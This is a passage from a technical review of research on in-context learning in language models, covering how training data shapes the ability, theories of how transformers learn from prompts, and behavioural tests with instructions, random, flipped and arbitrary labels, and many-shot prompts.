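| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 17.3 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 34.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 744 million | 38.6 | 24.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 24.0 |

Chen and colleagues report that removing parallel structures from the training text lowered accuracy by 51.1% in relative terms, averaged over the four model sizes. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it by only 1.5%. The models trained without parallel structures had lost much of their ability to use demonstrations, but they could still learn the tasks. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, the largest of them reached 62.4% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the same-sized model trained on randomly damaged text.

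Exact repetition accounts for only part of the effect. When the researchers left intact all pairs that ended in the same two words, accuracy still fell by 37.9%. On the task of copying the input, it fell by 81.8%, although the training text still contained its literal repetitions.

The experiment is better evidence about what can destroy the ability than about where it comes from. Chen and colleagues used models already pretrained on intact text, because training from scratch was too expensive. They then put a random token at the end of each later phrase, which trains a model to disregard the earlier one. They chose this noise because leaving those tokens out of the loss would have preserved any ability the models already had. The relative drop in ability was also smaller in the larger models, about 70% for GPT-2 Small and under 40% for Large and XL, and all four models tested are tiny by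 current standards.

Most experiments on training data, including this one, test demonstrations rather than descriptions. A heading such as "French vocabulary" above a list of word pairs is not a parallel structure, because the heading and the entries follow different templates. Chen and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show what kind of text makes a model respond to an instruction. The synthetic experiments below don't show this either, because their sequences contain only inputs and outputs. The 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues is an exception. Its small transformers learned from their training data how much to rely on descriptions, but each description was an estimate of some hidden numbers, not a sentence. Instruction tuning does use written instructions, but it usually starts from a model already trained on much of the web.

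### Recurring and rare items

With artificial data, researchers can vary one feature of the text at a time. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, started from two statistical features of language. Words are bursty, meaning that a rare word that occurs once in a document is likely to occur there again. Word frequencies are also roughly Zipfian. The r-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α, with α close to 1, so a few words are very common and most are very rare.

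Chan and colleagues trained a transformer on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence had eight drawings, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth drawing, the query, whose label the transformer had to predict. Every character kept the same label throughout training. In a bursty sequence, three of the first eight drawings showed the same character as the query. The transformer could then predict the label by copying it from the context or by using the pairing stored in its weights. The researchers call the second method in-weights learning.

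Two tests separated these routes. In one, the characters were new to the network and were randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1, so the network could get the answer only from the context, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the other, the query was a familiar character that did not appear in the context, so the network had to rely on its weights.

In-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences rose. With this share fixed at 90%, it also improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again with 12,800 characters, which the researchers made by rotating and flipping the drawings. It improved further when a character could have different labels in different sequences, or when its drawings varied more. All these changes make labels harder to memorise, or make memorised labels less useful, while the context remains informative. As in-context learning improved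 in these runs, recall from the weights got worse.

When the characters in the training data followed a skewed distribution with a Zipf exponent of 1, Chan and colleagues' transformer could both use the context to label new characters and recall the labels of the ten most common ones. With no skew, it could only use the context, and with a strong skew, it lost the ability to do so. Natural languages have a similar exponent, which is suggestive, but the best value may depend on the training set-up.

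LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks with the same number of parameters never rose above chance on the test with new characters, although an LSTM beat the transformers on GINC. Differences between the tasks may explain this. A network can identify one of GINC's five concepts from a running summary of the text, but in the Omniglot test it must match a new drawing with one several positions earlier, which attention heads do well.

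### From known tasks to new ones

A network that passes the Omniglot test has learned to match and copy, which it does the same way for every new character. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a network can work out a new function from its demonstrations. Each task was a list w of eight hidden weights. Each demonstration paired an input x with the output y = w·x plus noise, and each sequence contained 16 demonstrations. The researchers varied M, the number of different tasks in the training data, from a handful to about a million.

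They compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor knows the M training tasks and averages over them by Bayes' rule:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, where pᵢ is proportional to exp[−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²]

Ridge regression is optimal when the weights may be any draw from a normal distribution:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, while X and y collect the inputs and outputs of the demonstrations.

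An example with a single hidden weight shows the difference. Suppose the training data contained only the tasks w = 1 and w = −1, σ² is 0.25, and the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit w = 2 exactly. The memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to w = 1, the nearer of its two tasks, so it predicts 3 for the input 3. Ridge regression estimates w as 10/(5 + 0.25), or about 1.90, and predicts 5.7, close to the correct 6.

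With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer transformer behaved like the memorising predictor, doing very well on training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks increased, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Training longer, with more sequences per task, made the network more like the memorising predictor if the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, longer training made it more like ridge regression and better at new tasks.

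This is surprising because the memorising predictor minimises the training loss, however large M is. The networks above the threshold do well on new tasks but have a slightly higher loss than that predictor on the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. Their result also suggests a different explanation for the failures in the GINC experiment, where networks trained on five concepts may have had too few to generalise from.

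The threshold depends on the set-up. It was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 hidden weights respectively, so it grew far more slowly than the space of possible tasks. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps weights small, lowered the threshold. For a smaller network, it was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. These numbers don't carry over to language because, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how to sort text into tasks and count them.

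### An ability that can fade

More training can also remove the ability. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Omniglot experiment with bursty sequences only. Most of its experiments ran for 50 million steps, compared with 500,000 in the original study. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded while the training loss kept falling. Recall from the weights slowly replaced it, even though copying from the context could solve every training sequence.

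Adding layers did not prevent the fading. More characters or a moderate Zipfian skew postponed it. A penalty on large weights prevented it throughout the experiments, but the networks with this penalty could recall little or nothing from their weights. The fading also occurred when the researchers replaced the drawings with token vectors from the Llama models.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream, because networks with longer vectors lost the ability more slowly. A penalty on the feedforward layers, where other research locates stored facts, also slowed this decline, but a penalty on the attention layers alone did not.

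A later study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), suggests that strategies can cooperate as well as compete. On a task that either in-context or in-weights learning could solve, the network ended up with a combination of the two, "context-constrained in-weights learning". Cooperation between strategies may explain why in-context learning emerges at all before another strategy displaces it.

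Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, and as of 2023 they knew of no reports of this fading in them. The many rare words in natural text may delay the fading beyond the length of any actual training run.

### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that a trade-off between loss and complexity explains why training produces the predictor with the higher loss at all, and why that predictor is sometimes replaced later. They trained transformers on linear regression, on a classification task and on sequences of balls drawn from urns. In each case, the network's predictions were close to those of a memorising predictor or a generalising one, or fell between the two, depending on the number of training tasks D and training steps N.

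The theory treats training itself as Bayesian updating, with the two predictors as the hypotheses:

log odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K(M)^β − K(G)^β)

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K(M) and K(G) are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, each estimated as the size of a compressed file containing the predictor's code and data. A list of 10,000 tasks takes up much more space than the formula for ridge regression, so the second term favours generalising from the start. The first term grows with training and can eventually outweigh the second. The formula for the network's output is an average of the two predictors, weighted by these odds.

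Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of steps at which memorising takes over:

N* = [complexity term / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in the brackets would quadruple the training needed. With few tasks, memorising takes over almost immediately. With an intermediate number, the network generalises for a while and then stops, which is the fading that Singh and colleagues observed. With very many tasks, memorising may take over only after more training than is practical, so the network appears to have crossed a threshold for good.

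Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only the three constants α, β and γ to the networks' predictions. The formula then accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in linear regression and about as much in the other two kinds of data, including for values of N and D that they had not used in the fit. Because they specify both predictors in advance, the theory also avoids the objection that any behaviour can be called Bayesian if the tasks are chosen to suit it. They treat generalising as Bayesian too, with a prior that covers the whole distribution from which the training tasks came.

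Above the threshold, even networks with many training tasks drifted slowly towards memorising in the urn experiments, whereas Raventós and colleagues saw movement only towards ridge regression. If the drift is general, the threshold marks a very slow transition rather than a permanent change. But under the formula, the takeover time can also become infinite when there are so many tasks that the two predictors hardly differ.

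The theory covers settings with two candidate strategies, and its tests used sequences from the training tasks rather than new ones. The size of a compressed file only roughly indicates how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement. For example, wider feedforward layers led to more memorising, which the formula captures only through a different fitted value of β. Web text has an enormous variety of tasks, which in this theory favours generalising, but nobody can yet calculate ΔL or the two complexities for it.

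### A learning algorithm inside the forward pass

Ridge regression describes the outputs of a network that generalises, but not how the network computes them. In a rival to the account based on inference over tasks, the network carries out a learning algorithm on the demonstrations during the forward pass (one run from input to output).

Much of this research uses the set-up of *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), in which transformers are trained on prompts made from random linear functions of 20 variables and compared with least squares, the best possible method for that problem. Two later papers showed that a transformer with suitable weights can perform gradient descent. The construction in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) needs several layers in sequence for a single step, while the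 one in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) needs only one attention layer.

The algorithm to reproduce fits a linear predictor, y = Wx, to N demonstrations by reducing the squared error:

L(W) = (1/2N) × Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One gradient step with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) × Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the prediction for the query x after this step is

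ΔW x = (η/N) × Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

At the query position, an attention head without the softmax multiplies what it copies from each demonstration by a relevance score and adds up the results. With suitable matrices, the score for demonstration *i* is the dot product xᵢ · x, the copied value is yᵢ, and the last matrix multiplies the sum by η/N, so the head computes exactly the expression above.

With the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a learning rate of 0.2, one step of gradient descent moves W from 0 to 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, which gives a prediction of 3. The head computes scores of 3 and 6, and its output is also 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the layer also subtracts the current prediction for each demonstration from its output, which leaves remainders of 1 and 2. A second layer uses these remainders to add 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5,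 which brings the prediction to 4.5. A second gradient step gives the same result, and further layers bring the prediction closer to the correct answer, 6.

These weights exist, but training may not find them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this type on random regression problems with ten demonstrations each. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs scaled differently from those in training. Its weights matched the construction after the researchers corrected for equivalent scalings. Networks with several layers outperformed plain gradient descent because they also learned to adjust for the curvature of the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues consider it unclear whether training finds the weights in Akyürek and colleagues' longer construction.

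This layer differs greatly from a language model. It lacks the softmax that language models use. In the basic construction, each position holds both the input and the output of a demonstration, while a prompt spreads them over several tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues did find evidence that early layers can learn to combine them. Exact repeated steps also require every demonstration to receive information from all the others, but heads in a language model copy only from earlier positions to later ones. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

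### The context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a result that holds for ordinary attention with the softmax. Consider one block of a transformer, an attention layer followed by a feedforward network, and leave out the residual connections for simplicity. At the query position, the attention layer outputs a vector *a* if the prompt contains only the query, and *a* + δ if it also contains the context. The feedforward network begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix W. Without the context, the block gives exactly the same output if W changes by

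ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², multiplying ΔW by *a* gives Wδ, which proves that (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). For example, if *a* is (2, 0), δ is (0, 1) and W leaves vectors unchanged, then ΔW has a single nonzero entry of 0.5, and W + ΔW turns (2, 0) into (2, 1). ΔW is the smallest change to W that produces the required vector. Dherin and colleagues also prove a version for stacked blocks with residual connections.

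The theorem applies to any part of any prompt, so it covers the instruction "Translate English to French:" as well as demonstrations. If a prompt grows token by token, one can write the corresponding sequence of changes to W as gradient descent.

The theorem's generality limits what it can explain. It also holds for a network with random weights, which cannot translate anything. Dherin and colleagues point out that any sequence of changes to a matrix can be written as gradient descent on some loss. That form alone is therefore not evidence that the network is learning a task. The computer never calculates ΔW, which is only an equivalent description of the normal forward pass. ΔW also depends on *a*, so a different query requires a different change, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all inputs.

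To connect the changes with a task, Dherin and colleagues return to attention without the softmax. With specially chosen weights, the changes add up to one step of gradient descent on the squared error, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. Dherin and colleagues have no such proof for attention with the softmax. They rely instead on experiments with transformers trained on linear functions, in which the implicit changes to W closely followed the course of actual fine-tuning. These experiments cannot show whether the changes that correspond to a prompt in English would also resemble fine-tuning.

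## Behavioural tests of descriptions and examples

Few researchers can retrain a large language model on different text, but anyone with access to one can change a prompt and measure how the output changes. These experiments can show whether a model needs an instruction, whether it uses the labels in the examples, and how the answers change with model size.

### From a short cue to a list of examples

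The earliest tests used very short cues. Radford and colleagues wanted GPT-2 to summarise news articles without any training on summaries. After each article they put "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read"), which people often write before a short summary. They let the model generate 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. The average score for word overlap with human-written summaries was 21.4 with the cue and 15.0 without it. The cue made the output more like a summary, but the summaries were still poor, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0.

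A prompt can also leave out information the model needs. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the prompt indicated that this word had to end the sentence, and most of GPT-2's wrong answers were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it. When Radford and colleagues excluded very common words such as "the" from the possible answers, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 63.2%.

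For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues conveyed the same requirement with demonstrations. According to the lecture notes of Stanford CS324, a course on large language models, they rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, each with a gap at the end, an arrow and the missing word. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell from a previous best of 8.63 to 1.92. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. GPT-3 is also about a hundred times the size of GPT-2, so the improvement cannot all be due to the format.

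Demonstrations helped much more on some tasks than on others. The table combines results from Brown and colleagues with others that Stanford CS324 reproduces from the same experiments.

| Task | Measure | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA: questions about a given passage | Word overlap (F1) | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| TriviaQA: trivia questions | Accuracy | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions: questions people typed into Google | Accuracy | 14.4% | 41.5% |
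| German-to-English translation | BLEU | 27.2 | 40.6 |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. With a few dozen sentence pairs in its prompt, GPT-3 matched the best earlier score, 40.2, which came from a system trained specifically for translation. A single demonstration often produced about half or more of the gain from many demonstrations. It raised the CoQA score to 84.0 and TriviaQA accuracy to 68.0%.

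The WebQuestions row is the most revealing. GPT-3 had to answer from memory, and its accuracy almost tripled with demonstrations. Knowing which school Burne Hogarth founded doesn't help with a question about someone else, so the demonstrations are very unlikely to have supplied the missing facts. They probably showed GPT-3 what kind of answer counts as correct.

Larger models gained more from demonstrations. Brown and colleagues compared eight models with 125 million to 175 billion weights. They found that few-shot accuracy, averaged over 42 benchmarks, rose faster with size than zero-shot accuracy. They took this as a sign that larger models are better at learning from context. But larger models also have more existing abilities that a prompt can bring out, so the trend alone doesn't show whether GPT-3 learned these tasks from its prompts.

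### Translation without demonstrations

A few translated sentences cannot teach anyone French, so Reynolds and McDonell (2021) concluded in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that demonstrations of translation must mainly direct GPT-3 to an ability it already has. They called this task location. If they are right, a better-worded prompt should be able to replace the demonstrations.

They tested two zero-shot prompts for translating French into English. The "simple colon" prompt put the source sentence after the label "French:" and ended with the label "English:" on the next line. The "master translator" prompt gave the French phrase, followed by "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". They used BLEU scores to compare both prompts with OpenAI's original format on two versions of GPT-3, Babbage and Curie.

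| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, a prompt with just two labels and a colon did better than ten demonstrations in OpenAI's format, and adding ten demonstrations in the colon format barely improved the result. On the smaller Babbage, only the master translator prompt did better than OpenAI's ten demonstrations. Reynolds and McDonell explain that wording has an effect because GPT-3 imitates text written by humans.

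A single demonstration in the colon format lowered the score by more than five points on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that GPT-3 had often treated the example as the start of a story and the query as its next part. One pair of sentences in two languages is weak evidence that the text is a list of unrelated exercises, but ten pairs make that much more likely.

The experiment covers only one task, and it doesn't show that demonstrations are useless even for that task. Reynolds and McDonell could not reproduce OpenAI's published scores. With one demonstration, they measured 24.1 on Curie, while OpenAI had reported 31.4 for the model Reynolds and McDonell believed to be Curie. OpenAI's published score with 64 demonstrations, 38.3, is higher than any score in Reynolds and McDonell's table. Still, the zero-shot scores in the GPT-3 paper were low partly because of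 how its prompts were worded, and this made the demonstrations look more important than they were.

### One sentiment prompt, six versions

Translation is a poor test of whether a model can learn from demonstrations, because GPT-3 had already learned French in training. Most later experiments used classification, where a researcher can change the labels independently of the inputs. For example, a prompt might contain the instruction "Is the review positive or negative?", two demonstrations ("A warm and funny film => positive" and "Two hours wasted => negative") and the query "The cast is superb =>".

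Suppose one model can only do task recognition. It uses the prompt to identify a familiar task and ignores how inputs are paired with labels. A second model can only do task learning, so it learns the mapping from the demonstrations and has no prior expectations about which label suits a positive review. The two models would respond to changes in the prompt as follows.

| Version | Change to the prompt | Output with recognition only | Output with learning only |
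|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | positive | positive |
| Irrelevant instruction | A sentence about boiling pasta replaces the question | positive | positive |
| New format | A colon replaces each arrow | positive | positive |
| Random labels | A coin toss decides each label | positive | either label, at chance |
| Flipped labels | The good review has the label "negative", the bad one "positive" | positive | negative |
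| Arbitrary labels | "A" replaces "positive" and "B" replaces "negative" | A or B, at chance | A |

Real experiments use more than two demonstrations, because a single coin toss could leave every label correct by chance. The last three rows distinguish the two abilities. The second and third rows instead test an assumption of both accounts, that a model responds to the meaning of a prompt and not to its surface.

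### Wrong instructions and changed formats

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2022) tested how instructions affect models learning to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 instructions. Some were sensible, some were irrelevant (such as a remark about cooking), and some were misleading because they asked for a different task. The models often learned just as quickly with an irrelevant or misleading instruction as with a good one. The choice of answer words mattered more. The models learned more slowly when the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with unrelated words or swapped the two.

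In most of these experiments, Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned the models on up to a few hundred labelled examples, which changed the models' weights. An instruction adds little when the examples already determine the task, as the last row of the worked example in the theory section also shows. The results therefore suggest that models can do without a correct instruction when they have examples, but the same results are weaker evidence about prompts that contain only an instruction.

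In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changes of format can have large effects on accuracy, though they should matter even less than changes of instruction. They varied capital letters, spaces and separators in few-shot prompts, for example by writing "PASSAGE" instead of "Passage:". On one task, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B differed by 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats. The median difference was much smaller, at about 7.5 points. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity.

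In the Bayesian account, a text's format is evidence about its source. A page in capitals with odd separators may well be a badly scanned document in which answers are often wrong. If this explained why format affects performance, the same formats should work best for models trained on similar web text. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's performance correlated only weakly between models, so much of the effect probably comes from peculiarities of each network.

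Some of the apparent sensitivity also comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models, including members of the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Many evaluations compare the probabilities of fixed answer strings or accept only an exact match, so they mark a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently. When Hua and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each answer was correct, the differences between templates became much smaller. A change of format can alter how a model phrases its answer without affecting its ability to do the task.

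Tong and colleagues tested newer models with ambiguous demonstrations and found that the choice of demonstrations still matters. Clear and ambiguous demonstrations contain different information about the task, so this isn't a surface effect.

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the random-label test on 12 models, including GPT-3. They gave the models demonstrations of classification and multiple-choice tasks, usually 16 per prompt, and replaced the correct labels with ones drawn at random from the same set of options. Accuracy fell by no more than about five percentage points, and the models still did much better with randomly labelled demonstrations than with none.

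Min and colleagues also tried replacing the input sentences with text from an unrelated source, replacing the labels with random English words, and removing the pairing of inputs and labels altogether. Each of these changes usually reduced accuracy more than random labels did. The demonstrations helped mainly by showing the set of possible labels, the kind of input and the format, all of which help to identify a task.

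Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically. They derived a bound on the number of demonstrations a pretrained model needs to reach a given accuracy, and concluded that in their setting, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

Bayesian inference over tasks predicts part of this result. Suppose each label has a 90% chance of matching the text's sentiment under ordinary sentiment classification, and a 10% chance under a reversed version of the task. A matching label then multiplies the odds of the ordinary task against the reversed one by nine, and a mismatched label divides them by nine. Half of the random labels in a two-way task match by chance, so these factors roughly cancel and the odds stay close to their prior value, which favours the ordinary task because it is far more common.

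The cancellation fails for a third hypothesis, that the labels are unrelated to sentiment. Under this hypothesis, 16 labels, half of them wrong, have a probability of 0.5¹⁶, about 3,500 times their probability of 0.9⁸ × 0.1⁸ under the ordinary task. Even if arbitrary labels started with odds of only 1 to 1,000, an ideal predictor would now favour them by about 3.5 to 1 and divide its probability more evenly between "positive" and "negative". Min and colleagues' models kept giving the ordinary answers. Either arbitrary labelling had an even lower prior in these models, or they gave the labels less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes.

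### Flipped and arbitrary labels

Random labels remove the information in how inputs are paired with labels, but a model that ignored this pairing could score about the same as one that gave it moderate weight. When the labels are flipped, the demonstrations contradict the labels' ordinary meaning, so a model that follows the demonstrations gives the opposite answer to one that relies on the ordinary meaning.

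Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, made this comparison on several families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They increased the share of flipped labels in the demonstrations from zero to 100% but scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed fully flipped demonstrations would score well below 50% on a task with two possible labels. The accuracy of the largest models fell far below 50%, while the small models continued to give mostly ordinary answers.

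Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". The small models lost more accuracy than the large ones, many of which could still match each word to its class. Wei and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Min and colleagues, because large models can use the pairing of inputs and labels when it is consistent and rely on the labels' usual meaning when it isn't.

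Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced the terms task recognition and task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, and measured the two abilities separately. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. To isolate recognition, they kept the ordinary label words but assigned them at random. To isolate learning, they replaced each label word with an arbitrary symbol, used consistently, and removed instructions and other hints about the task. The fourth and sixth rows of the table show these two setups for the sentiment example.

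Even small models scored above chance with random labels, and neither larger models nor more demonstrations improved this score much. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose with model size and, in the larger models, kept rising with more demonstrations. This is the clearest behavioural evidence that in-context learning involves two abilities, because a single ability would not respond so differently to the same two changes.

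Neither test completely isolates what it is meant to measure. With random labels, a model can still learn something wrong from the examples, so the test may understate how well it recognises the task. With arbitrary symbols, a model could still rely mostly on recognition. It might identify from the reviews alone that the task is probably about sentiment, and then need to learn only whether "A" means good or bad, which is much less than learning to sort reviews by sentiment from nothing.

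Flipped labels leave a similar ambiguity. Suppose that reversed sentiment is on a model's list of familiar tasks, with prior odds of one to a million against the ordinary task. With the 90% and 10% figures above, each flipped demonstration multiplies these odds by nine. The odds are about 0.5 to 1 after six demonstrations and 4.8 to 1 after seven. From the seventh demonstration on, this model gives flipped answers, although it has only selected among familiar tasks. The web contains sarcasm and lists of opposites, so a model could have encountered a reversed task in training.

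Whether this counts as task learning depends on how finely one divides tasks. One can describe the reversed task as a single familiar task, as a familiar task plus a familiar operation (swapping the labels), or as a new mapping. The Stanford AI Lab post raised the same problem about GPT-3's success with arbitrary mappings from sports to animals.

### Hundreds of demonstrations

The prompts in these studies were short because the models had short context windows. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave hundreds or thousands of demonstrations to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model with a context window of up to a million tokens. Performance improved on a wide range of tasks, from translation to problem solving.

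One test had the model classify financial news as "positive", "neutral" or "negative". Other versions of the test swapped the meanings of these labels or replaced them with arbitrary letters. With a few demonstrations, the model was much more accurate with the ordinary labels. As the number of demonstrations rose into the hundreds, its accuracy with the swapped labels and the letters came close to that level. The model could also learn to classify lists of numbers by an arbitrary mathematical rule, a task in which no familiar label words hint at the answer.

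So the balance between the two abilities depends on both the model and the length of the prompt. A model that relies on the usual meaning of its labels in a study with 16 demonstrations may override that meaning in a study with 500. This is consistent with the Bayesian picture, in which enough evidence overcomes any nonzero prior, and also with a learning algorithm that needs many examples to fit a new function.

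On some mathematics and science problems, Agarwal and colleagues got good results from long prompts that contained many problems but no solutions. These prompts don't show how inputs map to outputs, so the gain must come from information about the kind of problem ahead. The team's main results concern a single model, and the order of the demonstrations could affect its accuracy even in very long prompts.

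### Tasks made of symbols

Label words and web text both provide hints that help a model recognise a task. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, removed most of these hints by generating artificial data for nine tasks. One task was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even number of zeros, and another was to decide whether "abcabb" occurred in a string of the letters a, b and c. Others involved mazes, reversed strings and the balance of a vending machine. De Wynter tested four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE), with up to 100 demonstrations and about 1.9 million predictions per model.

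Some prompts described the task correctly, some contained a description whose words de Wynter had replaced with random ones, and some had no description. The table gives accuracy averaged over the tasks and numbers of demonstrations.

| Description | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Phi-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57% | 56% | 50% | 48% |
| Random words | 32% | 43% | 39% | 44% |
| None | 28% | 43% | 50% | 50% |

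The last row excludes prompts with no demonstrations, which would have been empty apart from the query, and this exclusion makes the row look better. On average, a correct description clearly helped the two GPT models. But accuracy rose much faster with added demonstrations when the description was nonsense, and at 50 to 100 demonstrations the nonsense prompts were almost as accurate as the meaningful ones. De Wynter explains this with the same factorisation as Tong and colleagues, in which each demonstration reduces the description's share of the evidence.

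With two demonstrations and no description, the models averaged only 16% to 22% accuracy on four of the tasks. Most of the tasks have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The models were evidently producing outputs that the scoring program could not read, and de Wynter confirms that format errors lowered these scores. When the task was to complete a path through a maze, accuracy without a description rose from 9% with two demonstrations to 77% with 100. Such an improvement combines learning what an answer looks like with learning which answer is correct. When de Wynter excluded the unreadable answers, several of the trends weakened.

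The best average accuracy varied greatly between tasks. It was 94% for finding "abcabb", in prompts that also specified the rule in formal notation. This is about as high as possible, because de Wynter had mislabelled 5% of the data to detect memorised answers. The best average was 63% for checking a complete path through a maze, although a simple machine that reads the input once can solve both tasks. It was 16% when the vending-machine task required a number instead of a yes or no, and more demonstrations hardly helped.

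De Wynter uses a strict definition of learning from computational learning theory. A learner has learned a task only if its error is likely to stay below a set bound for inputs from any distribution, including one unlike that of the examples. De Wynter therefore tested the models on strings from sources increasingly unlike the source of the examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell with every type of meaningful prompt. It fell fastest with chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, even though these gave the best results on four of the tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning but not a robust one, because the models rely on regularities in the particular examples.

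A comparison with older methods is weaker evidence for this conclusion. De Wynter trained simple classifiers, such as nearest neighbours, for five tasks, and on three of them these classifiers beat the language models' best average. But the classifiers had 2,000 training examples, while the language models had at most 100. The study also excludes models that reason at length before answering, which de Wynter expects to do better but to have the same weaknesses on complex tasks.

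Shuffling the demonstrations made little difference in these experiments, but it greatly changed the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' small networks. De Wynter averages over many queries and prompts, which can hide large effects on individual prompts. In another test, GPT-4o did about as well or better on average when all its demonstrations were labelled "no", although its results varied more. Like Min and colleagues' results with random labels, this suggests that a prompt can help without showing how inputs relate to labels.

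### Correct predictions from an unstated rule

Liu, Wan and Liu (*Beyond Prediction*, October 2026) tested whether models that label new items correctly have found the rule behind the demonstrations, by asking them for the rule as well as the labels. Each item had seven or eight attributes with the values low, medium or high, and a label, "HELP" or "HURT". In one case, an item had the label "HELP" only if its first, second and fourth attributes were each low or medium. Other rules required at least one condition, or at least a certain number of conditions, to be true.

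The prompts contained 100 or 200 demonstrations. A failure to find the rule would mean little if several rules fitted the same demonstrations, so Liu and colleagues checked every possible rule of the relevant type. The correct rule was the only one that fitted in 47 of 48 cases with 100 demonstrations, and in all 48 with 200.

Liu and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models from 2024 and early 2025, with between 24 and 72 billion weights. The models labelled new items correctly 67% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the type of rule. The researchers then had each model write down the rule and used a program to apply it to the same items. The stated rules gave the correct label only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance, and contradicted about a third or more of the labels that the same model had predicted correctly.

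No model ever named exactly the right set of attributes. On average, the models listed between 6.6 and 7.5 attributes as relevant, which is nearly all of them, although the true rules used at most four. When Liu and colleagues gave them the correct rule in plain English, the models labelled 76% to 100% of new items correctly, so difficulty in applying rules does not explain these errors. Asking the models to reason step by step or to revise their rule did not reliably help.

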